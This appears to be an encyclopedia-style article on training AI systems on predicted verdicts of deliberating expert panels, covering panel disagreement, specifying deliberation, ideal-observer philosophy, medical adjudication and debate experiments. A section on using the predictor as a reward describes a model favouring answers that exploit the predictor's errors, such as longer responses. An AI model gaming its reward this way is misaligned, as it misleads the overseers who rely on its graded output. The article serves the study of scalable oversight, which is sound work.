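# Training AI on what a better-informed or more deliberative expert panel would conclude

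## What it means to train on a predicted verdict

Training on a predicted verdict is a way of supervising an AI system on questions that have no answer key and on which experts disagree. Developers teach the system what a panel of experts would conclude with more time, more evidence, a chance to argue, or help from an AI system. Holding that deliberation for every question is impractical, so a model predicts the outcome. Developers use this prediction as the training target in place of the experts' actual majority vote, which is the usual target. The idea comes mainly from research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

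### Why panels split, and what a majority vote leaves in

A computer can grade some AI output on its own, by running a program against its tests or comparing a number with a known result. It can't check medical advice or legal drafting this way, so developers turn to experts. HealthBench, a large collection of medical conversations for evaluating AI systems, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a given criterion. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had made it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, but the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

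*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians also disagree, with conflicting grades in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. A few harsh graders explain little of this, since which physician gave the grade accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had tagged part of the collection by the kind of uncertainty in each conversation, and graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of the cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty.

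That is only mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that better-informed experts would converge. The tags explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and 94.1% of the cases had two graders, so a typical split is one against one, with no majority. The missing context is also often absent from the patient's question, and a panel cannot recover it by thinking longer. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsy agreed with their own earlier reading 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded a case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement there comes from such inconsistency.

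Taking the majority helps with inconsistency. If five experts are each right on 80% of questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on about 94%. But if all five are wrong on the same 20% of questions, the majority is right on only 80%, and a panel of fifty with the same errors would do no better. Mistakes that most members make together are called *shared errors*. A model that learns to copy the majority also learns these errors, and they can't be detected from the votes because the panel appears to agree on those questions.

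The clearest measurements of shared error come from AI models, not human experts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges that compare the output of two systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons, the difference between the systems was statistically significant when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for correlated votes. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, therefore allows for two explanations of agreement as new judgments arrive, either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias.

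The evidence is thinner for people. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes two rounds of checking chatbots' medical answers for errors. First-pass annotators mostly agreed that the text was free of error. The medical experts and fact checkers who adjudicated afterwards were more likely to mark an error and to agree on it. The first-pass annotators could have read quickly and all overlooked the same things. The pattern could also come from a selection effect, because the first-pass annotators saw everything the chatbots wrote, while the adjudicators worked on different subsets that may have had more errors to begin with. The adjudicators were also different people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of more time.

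### Four verdicts on one answer

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 6,000 AI-written answers to hard clinical questions. Five physicians review each answer separately, each spending ten minutes on it and voting "sound" or "unsound". This takes 50 minutes of physicians' time per answer, or 5,000 expert-hours for the whole set.

One of the answers recommends a two-drug combination that a well-known trial supported. Four physicians vote "sound" and one votes "unsound". This four-to-one result is the *panel vote*, which records the experts' quick, separate judgments before any deliberation.

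The developer then sends the answer to a *deliberation procedure*, which sets out the members, the evidence, the time, the rules of discussion, any assistance and the decision rule. The panel searches the literature and finds two later trials that report harm in patients with the same kidney disease as this one. None of the five had read them. After discussion, all five call the answer unsound. This is the *deliberated verdict*, the outcome of a procedure that people actually carried out.

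Suppose the developer had never found the money for that deliberation. The procedure would still have led to "unsound" if someone had run it. The answer's *idealized verdict* is the outcome the procedure would have, whether or not anyone ever runs it. Despite the name, the panel has limited time and can be wrong. If a rerun might go the other way, the idealized verdict is better expressed as a probability.

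Finally, a model reads the question, the answer and the four-to-one vote, and estimates a 70% probability that the idealized verdict would be "unsound". This estimate is the *predicted verdict*. For most of the 6,000 answers, the developer will see only the panel vote and the predicted verdict.

All four verdicts could be wrong about whether the drug combination would harm the patient, which raises the question of why the developer shouldn't train the model to predict the truth directly. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of 2017 slides by Evans, addresses this question for a similar task, in which a model predicts what one person would think of a politician's claim after days of research. Evans answers that many judgments worth predicting depend partly on preferences, which are neither true nor false, and that the available labels are themselves expert judgments, some of them mistaken. The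 second reason matters more in the clinical case, because the developer has no record of the true answers to these questions, only better and worse ways of asking physicians about them.

### The three parts of the method

The method needs a deliberation procedure, a small sample of its real verdicts, and a *predictor*, the model that extends those verdicts to every item. Only a sample is deliberated because full deliberation takes so much expert time. In the invented example, it takes 30 expert-hours per answer, 36 times as much as a vote. Deliberating on all 6,000 answers would take 180,000 hours, or about ninety people working full time for a year. The developer therefore runs 400 deliberations, which take 12,000 hours. The votes bring the total to 17,000 hours.

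The predictor trains on 200 of the 400 verdicts, learning how the question, the answer and the five votes relate to the verdict that the panel eventually reached. The other 200 items, chosen at random, form the *audit sample*, on which the developer compares the real verdicts with the predicted ones. The developer must keep the audit verdicts out of training, or the predictor's score on them would overstate its accuracy. Half of the deliberation budget, 6,000 hours, therefore goes only to measuring how good the predictor is.

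In this scheme, the votes still serve as evidence about the verdict. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, distinguish fast judgments, which take people about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may involve long reasoning, research and discussion. They suggest collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, since a person's first guess is informative about their considered view and takes far less time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a short account of the same project by Ought, a research organisation that took part in it, estimates that one slow label could take five hours and describes the quick judgments as noisy labels. The invented panel's ten-minute votes play that role here, but they took 5,000 hours, in which the developer could have held 166 more deliberations. Whether the votes are a good use of that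 time depends on how much they reveal about the verdicts.

Models already stand in for expert graders, but with a less ambitious target. *GDPval* describes an automated grader trained to compare pieces of work as its experts did. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. That is a respectable imitation of individual experts who have spent an hour on a comparison, but it cannot show what they would have said after reading each other's reasons.

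### A label to imitate or a reward to maximize

A developer can use a predicted verdict in two ways. The first is as a label that a model learns to reproduce. The developer shows the model an answer together with the predicted verdict "unsound, 70%" and adjusts the model until its own output is close to that verdict. The result is a fast grader or, if the deliberation produced full answers instead of grades, a system that answers as the panel would. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes such a procedure, imitative amplification, in which a model M learns to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. *Amplification* is the general term for making an overseer more capable with time, copies or AI assistants, and *distillation* is the term for training a fast model to reproduce the slower process's output.

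The predicted verdict can be used as a reward that a chatbot is trained to maximize. Most chatbots have been trained in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to write what the reward model scores highly. If the predictor replaces the reward model, the chatbot learns to write answers that the predictor predicts an informed panel would call sound. This is attractive because people can often judge work they could not have produced, so the chatbot might come to write better answers than any member of the panel could.

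The danger lies in the predictor's mistakes. Write V(a) for the true probability that the deliberation would find an answer *a* sound, and P(a) for the predictor's estimate, so that

P(a) = V(a) + e(a),

where e(a) is the predictor's error. A model that imitates P on a fixed set of answers picks up these errors roughly as often as they occur. A model that searches for answers with a high P does something else: among answers of equal quality, it favours those with the largest e. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one unsound answer in twenty, and a system drafts a hundred unsound answers to the same question and submits the one with the highest score. If the mistakes fall independently, the chance that at least one draft slips through is above 99%. A predictor that is accurate enough to label a dataset may therefore be a poor thing to optimize against.

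In his slides, Evans makes the same complaint about easily collected signals, such as quick judgments or advertising revenue, which correlate with slow judgments at first but diverge from them as a system optimizes harder. Response length is a familiar example. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that reward models tend to score longer responses above better ones, and that tired or unmotivated raters may themselves rely on the rule that longer is better. Length should sway an informed panel less, but a model trained to predict the panel's verdicts might still score longer answers higher if they happened to do well among the 200 verdicts it learned from.

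### Where the idea comes from

In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested an early version of this idea, in which two people who disagree could bet on what a third would conclude after hearing them out. His post is now online as paulfchristiano (2020), *Of arguments and wagers*. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. Also in 2018, the slow-judgment project of Evans and colleagues tried to predict people's considered judgments from their quick ones.

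Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, has a section on "amplified oversight". The aim is feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as a human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the correct decision. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, along with "scalable oversight", more loosely for any use of AI to extend the reach of human judgment. DeepMind's wording describes an idealized verdict, with no limit on reflection and no stated endpoint. Nobody could hold that deliberation, so nobody could check a prediction of it directly. A panel with 30 expert-hours is a much lower standard, but a developer can convene it and compare its verdict with the prediction.

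## Specifying the better-informed panel

Before anyone can predict what a panel would conclude, the developer has to specify who is on it and how they deliberate. Allotting thirty expert-hours per answer doesn't settle how the experts use the time. Five physicians could spend those hours searching for new trials, arguing about trials they already know, or waiting for a stubborn colleague to give in, and their verdict might depend on which they did.

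### The verdict as a function

A verdict can be written as the output of a function:

Y = D(q, M, E, T, H, R; w)

Here q is the question, M the members, E the evidence they may use, T the time they have, H the help they get from software or other people, and R the rules for discussing and deciding. D is the deliberation, and Y is the verdict, "sound" or "unsound". w covers everything the developer doesn't control, such as who speaks first or which search term someone tries. V(a) is the probability that Y is "sound" for an answer *a*, taken over all possible values of w.

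The question put to the panel needs the most care, because "sound" can mean several things. A physician might call an answer sound if it follows current guidelines, if it would do this patient more good than harm, or if no competent colleague would object to it. More evidence won't settle which of these the developer has in mind. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) finds the same gap in theories that define a person's good by what a fully informed version of that person would want. The informed version still needs a standard for turning knowledge into advice, and the theories don't supply one. A panel also needs an instruction for cases with missing context, where HealthBench's physicians disagreed roughly twice as often as usual. The members could assume a typical patient, or they could call the answer unsound because it didn't ask for the missing context.

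The developer can name the five panel members or write a rule for drawing them from a pool. Naming them removes one source of variation, but a model trained on their verdicts learns the views of those five people. Kidney specialists would be more likely to know about the two later trials that reported harm, but people with the same training may share blind spots. If the developer leaves membership open, whoever convenes the panel can pick people who will agree with them.

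If every panel gets the same file of evidence, they all start from the same facts, but the person who compiles the file can determine their conclusion. If the file included the well-known trial but left out the two later ones, the panels would probably answer "sound". Panels that search for evidence themselves are harder to steer, though some will miss a trial that others find.

The panel's evidence needs a cut-off date, since a trial published next year could reverse the verdict. The philosopher Don Loeb objected to a similar limit in theories of a person's good, complaining that restricting the relevant information to the science of the day makes the account implausibly relative (quoted in Gwern's review of that debate, *Against utilitarianism*). This relativity does little harm in a training label as long as the developer records the date and replaces old labels.

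Extra time helps most on questions like the one about the drug combination, where the decisive facts are in papers that nobody on the panel has read. The developer could let each panel talk until it agrees, but then the most stubborn member may decide the verdict. A fixed limit avoids that and makes the cost predictable, though it will stop some panels while members are still changing their minds. If an AI assistant takes part, the specification must also name the model, its version and its instructions. Otherwise the target changes whenever the maker updates the assistant.

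Finally, the rules turn five opinions into one verdict. A good argument for discussion comes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, quoted in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006), who holds that people can't be trusted to find their own biases by thinking alone, while other people often notice them. But discussion also lets one confident member sway the rest, so the developer may want private votes before and after it.

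Suppose the final vote is three to two. A majority rule gives a verdict, a unanimity rule gives none, and a rule that reports the share of votes gives 60%. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at, rejects simple majorities. Under this proposal, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused preference of 60%. On a medical panel, that would mean giving more weight to a physician who is certain that the combination harms kidneys than to one who faintly favours it. This is reasonable if physicians who are more certain tend to know more, but dangerous if they are just more confident by temperament.

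The order in which views are combined and idealized also matters. In *CEV*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one contributor suggests combining people's wishes first and idealizing the combination afterwards, because people become harder to reconcile the further their wishes are extrapolated. The equivalent choice for a panel is whether members deliberate together from the start or deliberate alone and meet only to vote.

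### A vague specification and a complete one

If a developer skips all of this and the labelling form just asks for "what experts would say on reflection", a physician will probably report their own opinion. Four of the five physicians in the invented example think the combination is sound, and they presumably also think reflection would confirm it.

The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord described this problem for ideal observers, imaginary judges who know every relevant fact. In a passage that Kawall quotes, he argues that when people disagree about the effects of someone's character, they will disagree in exactly the same way about how such a judge would see those effects. The judge therefore gives them no common standard. The same thing would happen on the developer's form, and the four-to-one vote would be repeated as an estimate of what the better-informed panel would conclude.

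Convening a real panel under that phrase doesn't help much. One organiser gives the physicians ten more minutes and no library, and they say "sound". Another gives them a day and a database, and they say "unsound". Both organisers have followed the instruction. A complete specification for the invented example might look like this:

| Part | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|
| Question | Would following this answer do the patient described more good than harm? If a missing fact could reverse the verdict and the answer doesn't ask for it, the answer is unsound. |
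| Members | The five physicians who voted on the answer, drawn at random from a pool of 60 |
| Evidence | The patient's question, the AI's answer, and anything published by a fixed date; members do their own searches |
| Time | Six hours each: two of reading alone, three of discussion, one of writing down reasons |
| Help | A literature database, and no AI assistant |
| Rules | Private votes before and after the discussion; the majority of the final vote is the verdict |

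Every entry in the table is open to dispute. A kidney specialist might insist that any such panel include two others from the field, and could well be right. But another developer could follow the table and hold much the same deliberation.

### Why one specification can yield two verdicts

Two panels that follow the table exactly can still disagree. For example, one might find the later trials in its first hour, while the other never thinks to search for the two drugs together with kidney disease. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*. In his example, a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, whether because of true randomness, unknown causes, or a computation too hard to carry out.

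Suppose that each of the 6,000 answers has a usual verdict, and that any one panel reaches it with probability 0.92 (an invented figure). Two panels working independently agree if both reach the usual verdict or both reach the other one, which has probability

0.92² + 0.08² = 0.8464 + 0.0064 ≈ 0.85.

A predictor that always gave the usual verdict would match a single panel 92% of the time. No predictor could do better, because the other 8% comes from chance differences between runs. On the 200 answers in the audit sample, a perfect predictor would therefore appear to make about 16 mistakes. This calculation assumes that 0.92 is the probability of the usual verdict given all the predictor's inputs, including the five votes. Those votes provide a little information about how a particular run will go, because they come from the people who would deliberate in it.

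This ceiling is relative to a single deliberated verdict. It doesn't measure how often the usual verdict is medically correct, since panels can all make the same error.

The developer can't observe the 0.92, but can pay for repeat panels and count how often they agree. If they agree on a share r of the items, the ceiling on any predictor's accuracy lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. With r at 85%, that is between 85% and 92%. The ceiling is 92% if every item is equally uncertain, as in the example, and 85% if 30% of the items are coin flips and the rest come out the same way every time. In the coin-flip case, the developer could find those items and drop them, but the equally uncertain case needs a different remedy.

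Holding three deliberations per answer and taking the majority verdict would give the usual verdict about 98% of the time (0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08). It would take 90 expert-hours per answer, so the 12,000-hour budget would cover 133 answers instead of 400.

Randomness also makes a predicted verdict harder to interpret. A predicted 70% chance of "unsound" for the drug combination could mean that seven panels in ten would find the later trials and reject the answer, or that every panel would reject it but the predictor can't infer this from the question and the votes. A better predictor would help only in the second case, and the developer can't know which case applies without repeat panels.

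### Three grades of target

The developer runs the procedure in the table on only 400 of the 6,000 answers. The other 5,600 get predictions, and the audit sample shows how reliable those predictions are.

Other procedures are feasible, but nobody runs them. Twenty specialists could spend a month on the drug combination and write to the trial investigators for unpublished patient data. At 160 hours each, this would take 3,200 expert-hours, over a quarter of the deliberation budget, for one answer. A claim about what they would conclude is still testable, since anyone with the money could convene them. Until someone does, the developer has to extrapolate from shorter deliberations. If verdicts often change between ten minutes and six hours but rarely between six and twelve hours, a month of deliberation would probably change few more. This inference is weak, because the decisive data might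 take three weeks to arrive.

Some targets assume a panel with unlimited time or full information, which nobody could provide. Two examples are DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight, which assumes unlimited reflection, and HCH, an unlimited tree of people consulting one another. It is doubtful whether such targets have any verdict to predict. "The verdict after unlimited reflection" refers to something only if Y(T), the panel's verdict after T hours, eventually stops changing. A panel might reject the combination after six hours, accept it after sixty on finding a flaw in the later trials, and reject it again after six hundred. Another reversal remains possible however long the verdict has been stable.

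Kawall thinks that philosophers exaggerate how little people can know about an ideal judge's views. He points out that people can predict how a bat will react without being able to navigate by echo, and can likewise predict an omniscient judge without being omniscient. In a broad range of cases, people can get the relevant information and may then judge reliably. Reliability is enough for knowledge, even if they can't be certain or can't show that they know.

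This works for Kawall's example of torture, which any decent judge would condemn, but less well for 6,000 answers that the developer chose because the questions were hard. The developer also needs evidence that the predictor is reliable, which Kawall says knowledge does not require, but there are no verdicts from an omniscient judge to test the predictor against.

### Ideal judges and their critics

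Philosophers have mostly used ideal judges to explain what makes something right or good. In the best-known version, which Roderick Firth published in 1952, the judge is an ideal observer. An encyclopedia-style entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's six traits: it knows all nonmoral facts, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, has no personal interest in the case, feels no passion about it, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer's knowledge excludes moral facts because an observer who already knew what was right couldn't be used to define rightness. On such theories, as Kawall explains, an action is right because the observer would approve of it, rather than the observer approving because the action is already right.

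Peter Railton proposed a related account of what is good for one person, in which the person's informed self acts as an advisor. The person's good is what this self, "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", would want the actual self to want. In Shemmer's reconstruction, this account avoids problems with two simpler theories. The first equates a person's good with what they desire, but someone may desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The second equates it with what the person would desire if fully informed, but an informed self can differ too much from the actual one. For example, a labourer whose informed self had learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems would gain nothing from being handed a theorem to prove.

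Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would agree. A powerful AI system would work out these wishes and act on them.

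Sobel argued against the idea of a fully informed advisor in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To choose between two lives, the advisor must know what each is like from the inside, and may not be able to know this without living them. Gwern sets out the options in Sobel's argument. If the advisor lives the lives in turn and remembers them all, the memories change what the later lives are like. If the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, judgments made at different times may conflict, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

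Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion. Norlin (1995), in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, and an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard this advisor is to imagine, not that the advisor is impossible. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues instead that what matters is how people feel about a life while they are leading it, and that their preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for them.

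Most of this doesn't apply to a medical panel, because its members compare treatments rather than whole lives. But some treatments change a patient's life a great deal. To judge an answer that recommends dialysis to a frail 85-year-old, the physicians must evaluate a way of living that none of them has experienced, and six hours of reading may not tell them what it is like.

Rosati's other objection, which is harder for a developer to set aside, concerns the advisor's authority. She argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An advisor who understood everyone's feelings would be full of empathy, and a person without empathy might not care what the advisor wanted. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would like them to. Shemmer imagines an informed self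 who converts to a religion. The information permits but doesn't require the conversion, so the actual self can reasonably decline to convert. He suggests that such advice should count only if someone the actual person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it.

Yudkowsky has a rough scale for the same worry, which he calls *distance*. At a short distance, people would readily agree with their extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. The deliberated verdict on the drug combination is a short distance from the physicians who voted for the combination, since most of them would probably change their votes if they were shown the two later trials. This can be tested, because a physician who sat on no panel can read the written reasons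 in the developer's specification and say whether they are convincing.

Yudkowsky would trust warnings more than recommendations at greater distances. A developer could do the same by letting an unstable or barely intelligible verdict block an answer but never approve one.

### What a finite procedure escapes

A six-hour panel can't be incoherent in the way Sobel and Rosati allege, since people can actually hold one. Norlin notes that Rosati argues only against full information, and that she might accept a standard based on what a person is capable of knowing. Gwern also attributes the problem to requiring a judge who never errs. A judge who may err can forget things, contradict an earlier judgment or leave a hard case undecided, as real panels do.

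Path dependence affects finite panels as well. Of two panels given the same papers, one might read the well-known trial first and dismiss the later trials as outliers, while the other reads the later trials first and looks for flaws in the well-known one. This is a serious problem for a theory of ideal judges, because full information doesn't determine an ideal reading order, and if the order affects the final view, the theory doesn't yield a single verdict. The developer of a finite procedure can choose an order. That makes the verdicts more repeatable, but it biases every label toward the paper read first. Randomizing the order is usually better, because when a verdict depends on the order, repeat panels will disagree and the developer can see that they do.

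Specifying the procedure also removes much of the indeterminacy. "What experts would say on reflection" has no definite value for the drug combination, whereas the procedure in the table has some definite probability of producing "unsound", even if nobody knows it. The difficulty is then choosing the procedure. Asking the physicians to choose doesn't solve this, because they may disagree about procedures as much as about drugs. Asking what they would choose after deliberating requires a procedure for that deliberation, which also has to be chosen, and so on. Nor is it enough that the people who have been through a procedure approve of it, since a panel that spent its six hours being briefed by the drug's manufacturer might well approve of being briefed that way.

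On factual questions, a developer can compare procedures by testing them on older questions that later trials have settled. Whether two drugs damage a patient's kidneys does not depend on what a panel thinks, so the developer has a reason to prefer whichever procedure detects such damage more often. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a comment under gwern's post, asks why anyone should idealize a judge and compares the judge to a watch. People make sure that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Enoch meant this as a problem for theories on which the judge's attitudes create value. No trial could settle how much kidney damage is worth risking for a longer life, so choosing a procedure for that question is partly a choice of values that someone has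 to defend.

Even for factual questions, some of the numbers are arbitrary. Six hours and five members suit the budget, but there is no medical reason to prefer them to seven hours and nine members. The developer can test how much such choices matter by changing one at a time on a few answers. If specialists, larger panels and longer deliberations all lead to "unsound", the choice between them doesn't affect that label, but if they lead to different verdicts, the label depends on the developer's budget as well as on the medicine. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system that finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate should leave the problem open and call a programmer rather than guess. The developer could similarly leave answers with conflicting verdicts unlabelled until someone can review them.

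## Holding real deliberations to learn from

After writing a specification, the developer has nothing to learn from until some panels meet. The invented panel's six-hour procedure is one way to hold a deliberation, but it is expensive. Cheaper procedures correct different kinds of mistake, so the choice should depend on what the experts are getting wrong. The drug combination is a useful test case because none of the five physicians had read the two trials that mattered.

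### Four ways to get a slower verdict

In adjudication, which is common in medical imaging, experts grade every item independently, then discuss the items on which they differed until they agree. Half an hour of discussion among five physicians takes 2.5 expert-hours, a twelfth of the invented panel's 30, and unanimous items need no discussion time. Discussion works well for correcting oversights, since an expert who noticed something can point it out to the others, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone made, because nobody reopens a unanimous item. On the drug combination, the other four would have listened to the lone dissenter, but without new evidence they would probably have kept their view.

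In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A coordinator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again, for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The experts spend little time on each round, but they may wait days for the next one, and the coordinator has to write the summaries. Anonymity keeps a senior member's reputation from outweighing a junior member's argument. However, people can still drift towards the majority view they see in the summary, and they may overlook a good argument if the coordinator summarises it badly.

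In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and judges decide between them. Most of the work is preparing the two cases. The judges only have to read or listen, so they can be less expert than the advocates. An advocate for "unsound" would have a reason to search for trials that reported harm, whereas four satisfied physicians would not. However, the more skilful advocate may win with the worse answer.

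Finally, the same experts can judge the item again with more time or more evidence. Having five physicians search for two hours each takes ten expert-hours, and it directly addresses the problem of trials that nobody has read. Because the same people judge twice, the developer can also isolate the effect of the extra time, which was impossible in *Beyond Majority Vote*.

The invented specification combines re-judging with discussion. The developer can compare the ten-minute votes with the private votes before and after the discussion to see at which stage people changed their minds. If nearly all the changes come from the reading, dropping the three hours of discussion would halve the cost of each deliberation.

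### Retina specialists and their missed cases

An early, well-documented use of adjudicated labels in machine learning comes from eye screening. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic damage on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 images independently, then reviewed every image they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade.

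Measured against that final grade, the individual specialists caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote caught 88.1%. The remaining 11.9%, 25 of 210 images, were identified only in adjudication, and the majority had recorded no disease on 22 of them. Over the whole set, adjudication raised the majority's grade on 97 images and lowered it on 16.

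The specialists mostly erred by missing things, and adding more votes is a poor way to fix that. If each specialist has less than an even chance of spotting a lesion, adding specialists makes the majority less likely to report it. In a discussion, one person who has seen the lesion can be enough for the panel to report it. Krause and colleagues found 193 differences between the consensus and the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. Overlooked microaneurysms, which are minute bulges in blood vessels, accounted for 36% of these, and image artifacts such as dust spots for another 20%.

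These figures probably make adjudication look more accurate than it is. The standard of comparison was the same specialists' later verdict, and no independent test established whether the patients had the disease. The specialists also did not reconsider the retinopathy grades they had agreed on from the start, so any error they shared in those grades counts as a correct answer.

The specialists also revised the grading definitions as they deliberated. The official definitions left some cases unclear, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on sharper ones. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, some of them had been counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters when the protocol specified one. Krause and colleagues left the independent grades for that condition out of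 their later analyses. Part of the gap between the panel vote and the deliberated verdict may therefore come from wording, and a predictor trained on both will partly learn how the experts reinterpreted the definitions. Developers can reduce this problem by adjudicating a pilot batch and settling the definitions before they collect the votes.

Adjudication was slow, so the team used it on only 3,737 development images, a number equal to 0.22% of the training set. They used these images to choose the model's settings and kept the ordinary grades for more than 1.6 million training images. The adjudicated grades showed a benefit from higher-resolution images that the majority grades had largely hidden. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution seemed to improve the model's score by less than 1% when measured against majority grades. Against adjudicated grades, the score rose from 0.952 to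 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel at low resolution, and human graders had often missed these lesions too. The final model performed about as well as individual specialists, but it also had more data and a newer architecture, so adjudication alone doesn't explain its performance.

Later medical work suggests that adjudication doesn't always help. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes over which cells were dividing. In one, the original pathologists reached a consensus, and in the other a third pathologist cast the deciding vote. The two sets of labels differed by only 30 cells, or 0.22%, so models had little to gain from one method over the other. They scored 0.790 and 0.791 on a standard accuracy measure.

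The amount of discussion needed also varies widely. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026), three specialists agreed on 97.5% of lesion gradings before any discussion, mostly because the images showed no lesion. The raters in *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* (2026) were unanimous on only 47.2% of images, and a two-to-one vote settled nearly all the rest without discussion. A developer who picks hard clinical questions should expect a rate of unanimous agreement closer to 47.2%.

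Discussing only the worst splits saves money but can miss errors made by a majority of the panel. The panel in *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* (2026) met only when all three experts gave different answers, and otherwise took the majority answer. Under that rule, at least 22 of the 25 retinal cases would have gone undetected, because two of the three specialists had recorded no disease. A developer who adjudicates only split votes should also send a random sample of the unanimous ones to a full deliberation with fresh evidence, because otherwise errors shared by the whole panel will go unnoticed.

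### What discussion adds to a vote

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of these questions, after which everyone answered all eight again alone.

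The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. Answering a second time explains little of this difference, since accuracy on the undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also could not reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple formulas, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. In a laboratory repeat, 100 students rated shared arguments as the main way they had reached agreement.

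A single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first guesses, which matters to a developer who can pay for only one panel per answer. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups that had talked separately. Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart, and averaging across groups cancelled much of the error. The participants were lay people estimating numbers, and verdicts of "sound" or "unsound" are harder to average. Still, the result favours several short, separate panels over one long one, at least on questions where a short discussion is enough for members to share what they know.

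In a more recent test of debate, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 judgments by people recruited online. Each person chose between a true and a false statement on a technical subject, such as American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. In the main condition, they chose again after reading a three-round debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

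Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. The gain looks real, though modest. Because the judges started below 50% on a two-way choice, their accuracy would also have risen if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. But random switching would have produced about 1.4 corrections for every new mistake, whereas 19 of the 92 judges moved from wrong to right and only 4 moved the other way. Judges who began with the mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

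In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the judge could question it. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A panel can likewise become more confident through deliberation without becoming more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different subtopic after the debate. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before it. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result is compatible with no effect.

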